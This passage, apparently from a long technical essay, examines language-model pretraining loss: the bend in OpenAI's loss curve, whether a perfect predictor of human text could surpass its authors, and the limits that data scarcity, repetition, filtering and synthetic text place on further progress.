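If the floor is zero, OpenAI has removed only a sixth of GPT-4's reducible loss, and the next step would take relatively little compute. If the floor is 0.7, it has removed more than two thirds and could never reach a loss of 0.69. The dates do not rule out any of the four cases. At the 14-fold yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues assume, effective compute would grow 3,200-fold in about three years, and more than three and a half years passed between GPT-4 and OpenAI's disclosure. Pachocki evidently thinks the floor is below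 0.7, since he expects in the post that models will enter the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but the published losses alone do not establish that.

### Possible causes of the bend

One explanation is that OpenAI fell behind where it could have been and then caught up. Outside observers have suggested that part of GPT-5.2's training went wrong and that OpenAI fixed the problem in the next models, but OpenAI has not published enough to confirm this. Alternatively, OpenAI may have chosen to spend its compute on reinforcement learning during the flat years, because reasoning models were improving quickly, and to keep its base models cheap to run.

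Two observations support the catching-up explanation, whether the delay came from failure or choice. First, Mowshowitz finds that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, so part of the fall in early 2026 only brought OpenAI's newer models to a level the company had reached a year earlier. Second, the recent fall fits the scaling law better than the flat years do. With a floor of 0.5 and effective compute growing 14-fold a year, a loss of 0.83 would fall at about 0.135 a year, which is close to the 0.156 measured since February 2026 and much faster than the earlier 0.022. However, a higher floor would make the recent fall harder to explain with the scaling law, and catching up at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster too.

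Better algorithms could have helped both companies. Pachocki writes that a similar "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable as soon as 2027, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't attribute its recent gains to extra hardware alone. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and often far less. 机器之心 reports that he shared this because people tend to overestimate the compute behind these models. The disclosure doesn't cover the three unreleased models at the end of Anthropic's curve, and a gain at modest compute could come from better training text as well as from better algorithms.

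Magic, a smaller company, has published loss-based measurements of efficiency in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, whose title gives the claimed improvement. It tested models on its own codebase and on acquired private codebases. It estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark 3.3 times. Magic found faults in some of the software that calculates the open models' probabilities, and asked another company, Fireworks, to check the results. It also used different document-reading software to prepare the test text than it uses for training text, because a model can learn the quirks of such software and gain an unfair advantage.

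Improvements of this size would matter for OpenAI's curve. Because the curve's exponent is 0.155, a tenfold gain in efficiency removes 30% of the reducible loss. If the floor were 0.5, that alone would lower GPT-4's loss from 0.91 to 0.79. But Magic's figures describe its own methods and two other companies' models, so they don't show what OpenAI did in February 2026.

A larger share of code in the training text could also have produced part of the bend. Ivanov found a correlation between losses on code and on web text, which counts against this as the main explanation, but OpenAI could have changed its mixture more than the open-weight developers did. Losses for the same 13 models on ordinary prose would help settle this, because extra code alone should produce little or no bend there.

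A change in vocabulary may also distort the comparison. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI switched from the cl100k vocabulary for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k for GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. If o200k divides the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token equals 0.859 per old token. GPT-4o would then have improved on GPT-4 by 0.05 instead of 0.006, and the plateau would start at a lower loss. This could change our view of 2024, but a vocabulary change could explain a fall in 2026 only if OpenAI switched again, to shorter tokens.

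The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports the objection, doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data.

Random error from a small test set is unlikely to have produced the bend. Suppose single-token losses have a standard deviation of 2 and the test contains 100,000 tokens (both numbers are invented). The standard error of a model's average loss is then 2/√100,000, or about 0.006. The true error is larger because neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the differences between models are more reliable because all the models are tested on the same text. An error of this size could hide or create a gap like the one between GPT-4o and o3, but it could not create a fall of more than 0.1.

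A systematic error would be more serious. The post calls the test text OpenAI's "current main evaluation dataset", so the code may be fairly recent. GPT-4's training text would then lack many of the libraries and conventions in it, while a newer model's training text might include them. The loss could drop sharply once the training text reached the same period, without any general improvement in prediction. The loss could also drop if AI models had written part of the test code, because newer models may easily predict text like their own output. There is no direct evidence for either possibility. Testing all 13 models on private code written before 2022 would reveal either effect.

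The size of the fall and the sharpness of the bend probably have different explanations. Noise and vocabulary can't account for most of the fall. Anthropic's curve, although its bend is less clear, makes a real improvement in pretraining more likely. The ratio of seven depends heavily on OpenAI's unusually flat years. A company that had improved its base models steadily from 2023 could have reached the same loss by late 2026 without any bend.

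### Capability scores without a bend

METR reports no change of trend in early 2026 in either its own capability index, the MCI, or the ECI. If lower loss makes models more capable, a sudden change in the slope of the loss should show up in these scores.

Capability scores had started rising faster earlier, while OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted various curves to past data on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted these three best, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, which is based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. WeirdML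 gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

The ECI trend also accelerated at different times for different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, separates the trend by laboratory. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Others have attributed Anthropic's change to coding agents that speed up AI development, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic just adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If so, both accelerations came from training after pretraining, and neither coincided with the bend in OpenAI's loss.

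Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation in a note of 5 December 2026. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. They suggest that a model's performance depends both on how well it predicts each token and on how well it uses many tokens to work through a problem. Base-model loss measures only prediction, while the ECI and the MCI let models write as much as they need. OpenAI's models could therefore have improved mainly by using tokens better during the flat years, and more through better prediction in 2026, without a visible change in the overall trend.

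This explains why scores could rise while the loss stood still, but it explains less well why they did not rise faster once the loss began to fall. Suppose that an index gains 14 points a year, all from better use of tokens, and that better prediction then adds 5. The index keeps rising at 14 points a year only if the contribution from the use of tokens drops to 9 at about the same time. That could happen if OpenAI moved people and compute from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but otherwise it would be a coincidence. Nine months with few models may also be too short to reveal a modest change of slope. OpenAI's own scores would be a better comparison for its loss, because an index of the best models from all companies can reflect Anthropic's progress instead.

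Tests that forbid intermediate reasoning would show whether METR's explanation is right. If it is, OpenAI's scores on these tests should follow its loss, improving little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and sharply after that.

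## What a perfect predictor of human text could do

If a developer reached the floor, wherever it is, the reducible loss would be zero and the model's probabilities would equal the true probabilities p₀. Text sampled from the model would then have exactly the same statistics as human writing. People disagree about whether such a model would be far more capable than the humans who wrote the text or only about as capable.

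Part of the disagreement comes from the word "perfect", which can mean either matching the source of the text exactly or learning everything that can be learned from existing text. Suppose several laboratories will measure the melting point of a new alloy next year and all publish 1,204 °C. A model that matched the source exactly, and so had zero reducible loss, would already give that figure a high probability after a description of the alloy. It would therefore predict facts that no person knows, almost by definition. But nobody can learn the figure from today's text unless other facts in the text imply it, just as no reader of the Santa Fe process can predict a fact on its first appearance. Training on a fixed archive can at most produce a model that has learned everything it can from existing text, and such a model might not predict facts that no person knows.

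### Predicting can be harder than writing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, rejected the idea that a model trained to predict human text cannot surpass humans in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that predicting text well requires understanding the reality behind it, including the thoughts and feelings that lead people to write what they do. He suggested that one could then ask the model what a person of great insight would do. Even if no such person exists, he said, the model could extrapolate from ordinary people to a decent degree, though not indefinitely.

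In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) adds that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A person can multiply primes and then write down the product followed by its factors, but a model has to factor the product to predict them. Scientists write a results section after doing the experiment, whereas the model has to predict the outcome from the preceding text. A person can write 7 × 8 = 54 by accident, but to expect that mistake a model needs to represent both the multiplication and the person's habits. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same argument against the view that the smartest authors set a ceiling on a model's ability.

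An artificial game shows how a predictor could outdo everyone in its training text. The game has 100 yes-or-no choices, all players choose at random, and each written record begins with the player's final score. The best score in a million games would be about 74. But after the heading "score: 100", the true probability of the right choice is 1 at every turn. A model that had learned how the score depends on the choices would play perfectly after that heading, despite having seen only random play. Its performance is limited by the information about causes and effects in all the records together, not by the best single performance.

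However, getting this right barely lowers the loss. The heading "score: 100" would occur about once in 10^30 games, so a model that played badly after it could have almost exactly the same loss as a perfect predictor. Whether the model extrapolates correctly depends on how it generalises to headings it has never seen. Sutskever's proposal has the same problem, because the training text contains nothing by the imaginary person of great insight.

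Yudkowsky also calls it a mathematical truth that the training task is harder than being a human. A critic replied in the comments that this compares nearly perfect prediction with typical human performance. People also face tasks of unlimited difficulty, such as predicting every signal from their own retinas, but they get by without the superhuman ability this would take. Yudkowsky accepted a more modest reading, that training on such a task doesn't guarantee a model will stop at human level. This refutes the claim that a model can't exceed human level just because humans wrote the training text, but it doesn't show that training will get past that level. Training can reward an ability that a model can't learn, as happened with rule 30 in experiments by Finzi and colleagues.

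### The case for a ceiling

Sceptics argue that a perfect predictor would continue a prompt the way human authors would. After "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", existing text might continue with a statement that no cure is known, a speculative theory or an advertisement. Even if a model had learned enough to work out a cure, printing it would be a bad prediction, because no author knows it. More training on the same text would make the correct answer less likely.

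If a prompt presented the text as a page from a medical textbook of 2050, a good predictor would continue it as fiction or as a discussion of prompting, because that is where such openings appear today. Prompts select among the kinds of text that exist, and no existing text was written by people who know the cure. On this view, fine-tuning a model to answer questions doesn't remove the problem, because the model then predicts what the writer of the example answers would say, and that writer doesn't know the cure either. A detailed enough prompt might lead the model to the answer, but writing it could take nearly as much work as finding the cure.

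The text may also fit many explanations of what caused it, especially when it has many authors and errors. A perfect reasoner would then remain uncertain which explanation is right. Scientists narrow down such explanations with experiments, which a model trained on a fixed archive cannot run. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports a related result by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. They gave a model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model found a different law of gravity for each system, each with its own errors, and missed the single law they shared. That model learned from orbits, not text, and was far from a perfect predictor, so the result illustrates the difficulty but does not show that a perfect predictor would face it.

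Better prediction could even remove some abilities. Children learning English often say "goed" because they apply a rule more consistently than adults do, and they later learn the exception. A partly trained model might do sums more reliably than the people who wrote its training text. Suppose that people get a certain sum right 90% of the time and otherwise all write the same wrong answer. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99.9% has a loss of 0.69 on this text. Lowering that probability to 90% reduces the loss to 0.33, the lowest possible, but makes the model wrong 100 times as often.

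This last argument also shows the weakest point in the case for a ceiling, which is the assumption that a model has learned only what it writes. In the example, the better predictor still gives the right answer the highest probability, so a developer who always takes the most likely answer gets the correct sum every time. The extra training has only added information about human mistakes. Similarly, a model might have learned enough to solve a problem without ever stating the solution, and later training might bring the solution out. AI systems have since proved long-open theorems, but those systems were more than base models, so the proofs do not settle what prediction alone can do.

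The Alzheimer's example also favours the sceptics because the problem is famous. A prompt could instead state a true but unproved lemma from an obscure area of algebra, in the style of a journal article, followed by the word "Proof". Mathematicians who have written that much usually have a proof, so the most likely continuation is a correct one, and a perfect predictor would have to find it. When the prompt states a famous conjecture, the text after "Proof" more often contains a mistake. Such a predictor could therefore go beyond existing knowledge when the prompt looks like it was written by someone who knows the answer.

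### Passages that no test can tell apart

Both sides assume that good next-token prediction produces good longer passages. This assumption could fail if small errors accumulate. Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that, under certain conditions, small errors do not accumulate.

The theorem concerns tests that read a document up to some point, then the next k tokens, and output 1 or 0. For example, a test might output 1 if those k tokens contain a grammatical error. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on the real ones. According to the theorem, minimising next-token loss yields a model for which no test up to a given size has an advantage above a chosen level ε.

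The proof works by turning a successful test into a better predictor. Suppose that some test has advantage a. Take the model's probability for each possible k-token continuation, multiply it by e^(−a) if the test outputs 1, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The new model produces fewer of the passages that gave the old one away. If this is done for successive blocks of k tokens, the loss per token falls by at least

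a² / 4k

A developer can therefore train a model to the lowest loss possible for its size, then train a slightly larger one. If the larger model's loss is lower by less than ε²/4k, no test of the given size can have an advantage above ε against the smaller model, because the larger model could have included such a test and used it to lower the loss further. The developer doesn't need to know what the tests are. If the starting size is chosen at random, two models are enough at least 90% of the time. The required model size is polynomial in k, 1/ε and the size of the test, and doesn't depend on document length.

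For passages of 100 tokens and an advantage of 5%, ε²/4k is about 0.000006. A change in loss far too small to see on a laboratory's published curve can therefore be the difference between a model that writes coherent passages and one whose passages a simple test can distinguish from human text.

The theorem covers recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers that most language models use, and makes the strong assumption that training finds the lowest possible loss at each size. The network may also need a running time that grows faster than exponentially with k. Factoring shows why so much time may be necessary. A small test can check proposed factors by multiplying them and comparing the result with the original number, so a model that passes it has to factor. Cao and Vempala separately show that language models fail to factor large enough numbers, assuming that factoring is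 as hard as most researchers believe.

Within those limits, the result helps to explain why models trained one token at a time can write grammatical and consistent passages. A small network can check derivations, so a large enough model trained only on correct ones would write correct ones too. But the theorem compares the model only with its training text, so doing better than that text counts as a prediction error. If 10% of the derivations in the text were wrong, a model that never made a mistake would fail, because the test would detect errors in the real passages and none in the model's.

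### Chess models that outplay their teachers

A developer can make the output differ from the source text without further training by changing how the program chooses tokens. At a temperature of 1, the program draws each token with the probability the model gives it. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens more strongly, and near zero the program almost always takes the most likely one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that this can be enough to outperform the people who produced the data. They trained separate language models, each with 50 million parameters, on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The games came from the chess server Lichess, whose archive for January to October 2023 contains about a billion. The models learned to predict the game records character by character, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings.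 Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The first model was therefore at least 450 points above any player in its training data, which corresponds to an expected score of about 93% under the standard rating formula. At a temperature of 1, neither model surpassed the players it was trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature.

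Temperature matters because, with unlimited data, the model's probabilities equal the average of the players' probabilities, and a group's average result cannot exceed that of its best member. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor therefore can't outperform the best player at a temperature of 1, if every player is equally likely to be the one moving in any position. If some players are more likely than others to reach a position, the predictor might do better by giving them more weight there.

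Sampling at low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose three players face the same position, and each plays the good move 40% of the time and a different blunder the other 60%. A model that averages the players gives the good move a 40% probability and each blunder 20%. At a temperature of 1, the model is no better than the players, but near zero it plays the good move almost every time. If all three players preferred the same blunder, the model would play that blunder instead.

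The moves fit this explanation. When the team lowered the temperature of the weakest group's model from 1 to 0.001, it chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time instead of 23%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, and avoiding a few blunders can decide a game.

The vote also helps when players have different strengths. If each expert plays well in one kind of position and chooses at random in the others, a low-temperature model can play well in all of them. The researchers think the 1500 model failed because its teachers' errors were too similar. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player lacks knowledge that a 2000-rated player has. Consistent with this, moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. But there were only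 three limits, so the evidence that variety is the cause is modest.

So even ordinary next-token prediction can produce a model that outperforms the best individual author. The consensus of many authors may still limit it, since a majority vote can't produce a cure that none of the voters has thought of. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

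### Truths that nobody has written down

A predictor also gives some probability to statements absent from its training text, and some of these are true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much, using an old statistical rule that the chance of the next observation being new is roughly the share of past observations seen exactly once. If 20% of the documents in a training set state a fact found in no other document, about 20% of future documents should contain a fact missing from the set. A well-calibrated model gives unseen statements roughly that much probability in total.

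Most unseen statements are false, but the paper assumes a frontier of plausible ones, each with a chance between α and β of being true. If we ignore calibration error and other small corrections, the expected probability of a discovery lies between these limits:

α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ P(discovery) ≤ βμ

Here μ is the share of facts seen once, and ρ is the share of the model's probability for unseen statements that falls outside the frontier. With μ = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, between 1% and 10% of what the model generates would be new and true. The model would also generate false statements. If a quarter of its frontier statements are true, it produces three false ones for each discovery.

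To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and DNA changes with specified effects on gene regulation. They counted a discovery only when a model exactly reproduced an answer that had appeared after its knowledge cutoff. In both model families tested, models made more discoveries when their training sets had more facts seen only once. The link weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

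These results count against the view that a predictor can only repeat what people have written. But a new formula of a familiar kind is a much smaller step than a new theory. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models could deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but are structurally incapable of proposing them. Einstein had too little experimental data to reach general relativity by generalising from observations, and Zahavy thinks a model would need a physically realistic simulation of the world to make the same leap. A theory that improves few predictions of existing text lowers the loss only slightly, so training only weakly favours it. Lowering the loss is therefore unlikely to produce such a discovery, but this is a weaker conclusion than Zahavy's claim that it is impossible.

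Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a direct test in which a model is trained only on text from before 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity. Independent researcher Michael Hla tried something similar with text from before 1900. According to 张, the model once described light in the photoelectric effect as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to light quanta. But it mostly failed, imitating the style of old physics without correctly relating the phenomena to one another.

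Hla's experiment is weak evidence about what a perfect predictor could do. One of the series' base models had 3.3 billion parameters, and *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, compared with trillions of tokens for a modern model. That version was also trained by reinforcement learning on observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, so its successes wouldn't be due to prediction alone. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard base model's training data included some text written after 1900.

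Text written after the cutoff is hard to keep out of the training data because some archived documents are misdated and some old books have modern introductions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with 2,344 historical events. Without leaks, a model should assign lower probability to descriptions of events after the cutoff than to descriptions of earlier events, and should fail to recall the later events' dates. But that failure is weak evidence unless the model can recall the dates of earlier events.

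Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger, 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Descriptions of events after the cutoff were more surprising, with the clearest rise in the 1950s and 1960s, after which the level flattened. The filtering was imperfect here too, since 张 reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

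The same team gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some of the problems. No author in the training text had ever seen a computer program, so the models were applying patterns from old text to a task that did not exist when it was written. The examples in the prompt showed the models the language, so this tests learning from new information, not discovery. Levine and colleagues also plan to measure how forecasts of later events improve with model size. If larger models trained on the same old text predicted those events better, lowering the loss on a fixed archive would give them knowledge that its writers did not have.

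## More text, repeated text and synthetic text

The models trained on pre-1931 text used an archive that could not grow. Other models are subject to a milder form of this limit. In the saturation argument, a developer can draw any amount of text from one unchanging source, but people have written only a finite amount. Continued scaling therefore eventually requires repeating old text or adding text of another kind, which changes the distribution.

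### How much text is left

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Their 2024 revision, which Epoch AI's article of the same title summarises, put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gave an 80% chance that training would use it up between 2026 and 2032. The estimate rose because carefully filtered web pages proved at least as good as books and papers, and because models can usefully train on the same text several times.

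The date also depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and training text. Companies often overtrain, meaning that they train a smaller model on more text than is optimal for the training budget, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Epoch AI projected that the stock would last until 2027 if developers overtrained fivefold, but only until 2025 if they overtrained a hundredfold. Patel and Han, in a September 2026 article for the Dwarkesh Podcast, write that frontier models are overtrained by up to 100 times, so the shortage may already have begun.

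Using the rest of the stock would barely change the average loss. In the two Chinchilla fits, the loss from limited text is 0.03 to 0.07 at 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, and 0.01 to 0.03 at 300 trillion. But the extra text could still matter for capabilities. In the quantization model, the number of skills that a large enough model can learn grows as the amount of text to the power 1/(1 + a). With a = 0.34, twenty times as much text allows about nine times as many skills.

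### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what repeated text is worth. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size that read 178 billion different tokens once. The team proposed a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

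D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first reading, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs, or passes through the text, count as 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 epochs count as 10.5. The equivalent amount of fresh text never exceeds 16 epochs, no matter how many times the text is repeated.

Extra epochs can raise a model's loss, although this formula implies that they never do. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared models trained on repeated text with models that had read the same text once and with models that had read an equal amount of fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at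 300 tokens per parameter. About a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss than runs of a single epoch on the same text.

Compared with fresh text, repetition raised the loss, in bits per byte, by approximately

ΔL = 0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = R · N/U

and N is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of the model therefore roughly doubles the cost of repetition. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters after 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, spending more compute makes the model worse, whether it goes to size or to epochs. This is saturation in a strong sense, although it comes from the shortage of text and not from the text's entropy.

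Much of it also comes from the training method. A large model that rereads a small collection starts to memorise particular documents, which doesn't help it predict new ones. Kim, Kotha and colleagues countered this in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1, but the largest models trained on 200 million tokens of web text did best at 3.2. With stronger weight decay, loss kept falling as models grew, whereas at the usual setting a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

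The team also trained several models on the same text with different random seeds and averaged their outputs. Such a group is called an ensemble.

| Method, with 200 million unique tokens | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best size and number of epochs | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, unlimited number | 3.34 |
| Ensemble with unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 |

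The last three rows are extrapolations. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. It would need 3.75 times as much text to match the best ensemble they actually trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each.

These gains do not appear to lower the floor on loss. In experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the fitted curves for all the methods approached a loss between 1.89 and 1.96, at nearly the same rate. Using a better method is like multiplying the available text by a constant. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, the rate the team cites, and developers split that growth equally between larger models and more text, the need for text doubles every year. A fivefold saving then postpones the shortage by less than two and a half years.

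*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* adds another safeguard against memorising. Besides the ordinary text, the model trains on copies with some input tokens hidden at random, and has to predict the next token from what remains. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, in experiments with 200 to 400 million tokens and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The largest benchmark gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing gives 50%.

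The paper's fitted curve for very large models has a floor of 0.31, compared with about 1.9 in Kim and colleagues' work, although both teams used text from the same web collection. A difference in vocabulary is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap. Experiments with so little text can measure how much a method saves, but they don't reliably estimate the irreducible loss.

### Choosing better text

Developers have also improved their models by choosing different text. Patel and Han measured how much this contributed between 2019 and 2025. For each year they took one published training recipe, from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and one public text collection. The first collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users recommended. The last was UltraFineWeb, drawn from a much larger part of the web and filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text. They trained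 models with different combinations of recipe and collection and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text matched the oldest text's score with 12.0 times less compute, while the newest recipe reduced compute by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains were independent, together they would reduce compute by a factor of 44. But Patel and Han estimate the joint gain at 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Either the gains overlap or the estimates contain large errors.

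This matters for the saturation argument because "Meek Models" assumes that better algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.8 each year while the distribution stays fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress might come from better data. If so, much of the past progress came from changing the distribution, and progress would have been slower if the distribution had stayed fixed.

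A budget of 10^19 FLOP is ten million times smaller than 10^26, so the results may not hold for frontier models. Some improvements in model design matter only in large runs, for example because they keep training stable. Small models also have little capacity to spare, so they benefit more from careful data selection. The benchmarks may also favour certain collections. The Pile, which includes medical papers, patents and computer code, scored worse than OpenWebText, perhaps because the tests are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

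Filtering seems to help less as compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five common filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version. The test texts came from cleaned or educational collections, so the discarded pages had helped the models predict good writing.

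Large models could even learn from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, presumably because these still show which words belong together. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, with an archive of 240 trillion tokens, models will train better without the filter from about 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times their figure for current frontier pretraining. That is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens. *Introspective X Training* (2026) found a related effect at far lower compute. Models trained only on the highest-quality text got worse on two benchmarks beyond about 10^21 FLOP, apparently because they had run out of such text.

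Changing the mixture of training text can also make a rare skill common. If a developer raises the share of mathematical proofs from 0.1% to 1% of the text, every skill that only proofs require is needed ten times as often, and in the quantization model a network of the same size learns more of them. The benefit can extend to other subjects. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could help as much as doubling the text, even on tests of ordinary language. But the shares must add up to 100%, so raising one lowers others. Patel and Han describe the better collections as mostly different selections from the same archive, so this source of progress is also finite.

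### Text written by models

Leading laboratories have used models to write training text for some years. According to SemiAnalysis, cited in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (Lee, 2024), Anthropic used the unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus to write training text for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As with other distillation, this may only have brought the smaller model closer to the larger one's abilities. To test whether synthetic text can replace missing human text, researchers need a generator trained only on the original collection.

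In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) met this condition. They first trained a model on a fixed collection and searched the collection for pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it. They then trained the model further to write the second document of each pair from the first. Next, they gave it random documents from the collection and had it write a new related document for each. Given a guide to coffee houses in San Diego, for example, it wrote an essay on espresso machines. Finally, they trained a fresh model on the real and synthetic text together.

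The researchers compared the result with a model trained on the same real text 20 times, and with one trained on far more real text. All the models had 3 billion parameters, and those in the same column were trained on the same total number of tokens.

| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Total training tokens | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Unique real tokens | 10 billion | 50 billion |
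| Synthetic tokens | 75 billion | 125 billion |
| Average accuracy with repetition only | 49.5% | 56.6% |
| Gain from synthetic text | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Gain from far more real text | 5.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Synthetic text's share of that gain | 43% | 49% |
| The same share for perplexity on web text | 52% | 17% |

On question-answering benchmarks, the synthetic text gave nearly half the benefit of more real text. In the larger experiment, however, synthetic text did little to improve the prediction of web pages (last row). The differences are small, though, and on three of the seven question sets synthetic text appeared to help more than real text, which is probably noise. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the generator and write the documents, so the method suits a developer who has enough compute but too little text.

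### Does model output make models worse?

A model trained on another model's output also learns that model's errors. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to the effect of repeating this over several generations. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the result, rare events disappear from the output and its range narrows. Random sampling alone can cause this. If one document in 10,000 mentions a certain fact, a sample of 10,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact can't learn it or pass it on.

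Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally throw away their old text. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories, with each model writing stories for the next. The loss on the original kind of story rose with each generation when the researchers replaced the old stories with the new ones, but it stayed level or fell when they kept all the old stories and added the new ones.

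They also proved the difference for a simple linear model. Suppose that replacing all the data adds one unit of error per generation, giving 100 units after 100 generations. If all the data accumulate instead, the new data make up only 1/i of the total in generation i, and their contribution to the error shrinks to 1/i². The total error they add stays below 1.65 units, however many generations follow. This limit depends on keeping the original data. If each generation gets a larger but purely synthetic dataset, the contributions shrink only as 1/i, so the total is 5.2 units after 100 generations and grows without limit.

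Researchers continued to disagree about model collapse. *Context Collapse* reports a proof by Dohmatob and others that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites some work arguing that accumulating data only delays the decline, and other work in which the error levels off. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with purely synthetic training data, but a high enough share of real data keeps training stable.

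Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that keeps growing from one generation to the next. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the word for a model that does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model whose error has levelled off could meet the second definition without meeting the first. Endless decline seems unlikely for laboratories that keep their human text. Their models could still stop improving as more synthetic text is added, which would be a form of saturation.

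### Why generated text can help without adding facts

Information theory limits what synthetic text can contribute. Let W be some fact about the world, X the original text, and S the text written by a model that has learned only from X. Then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; X)

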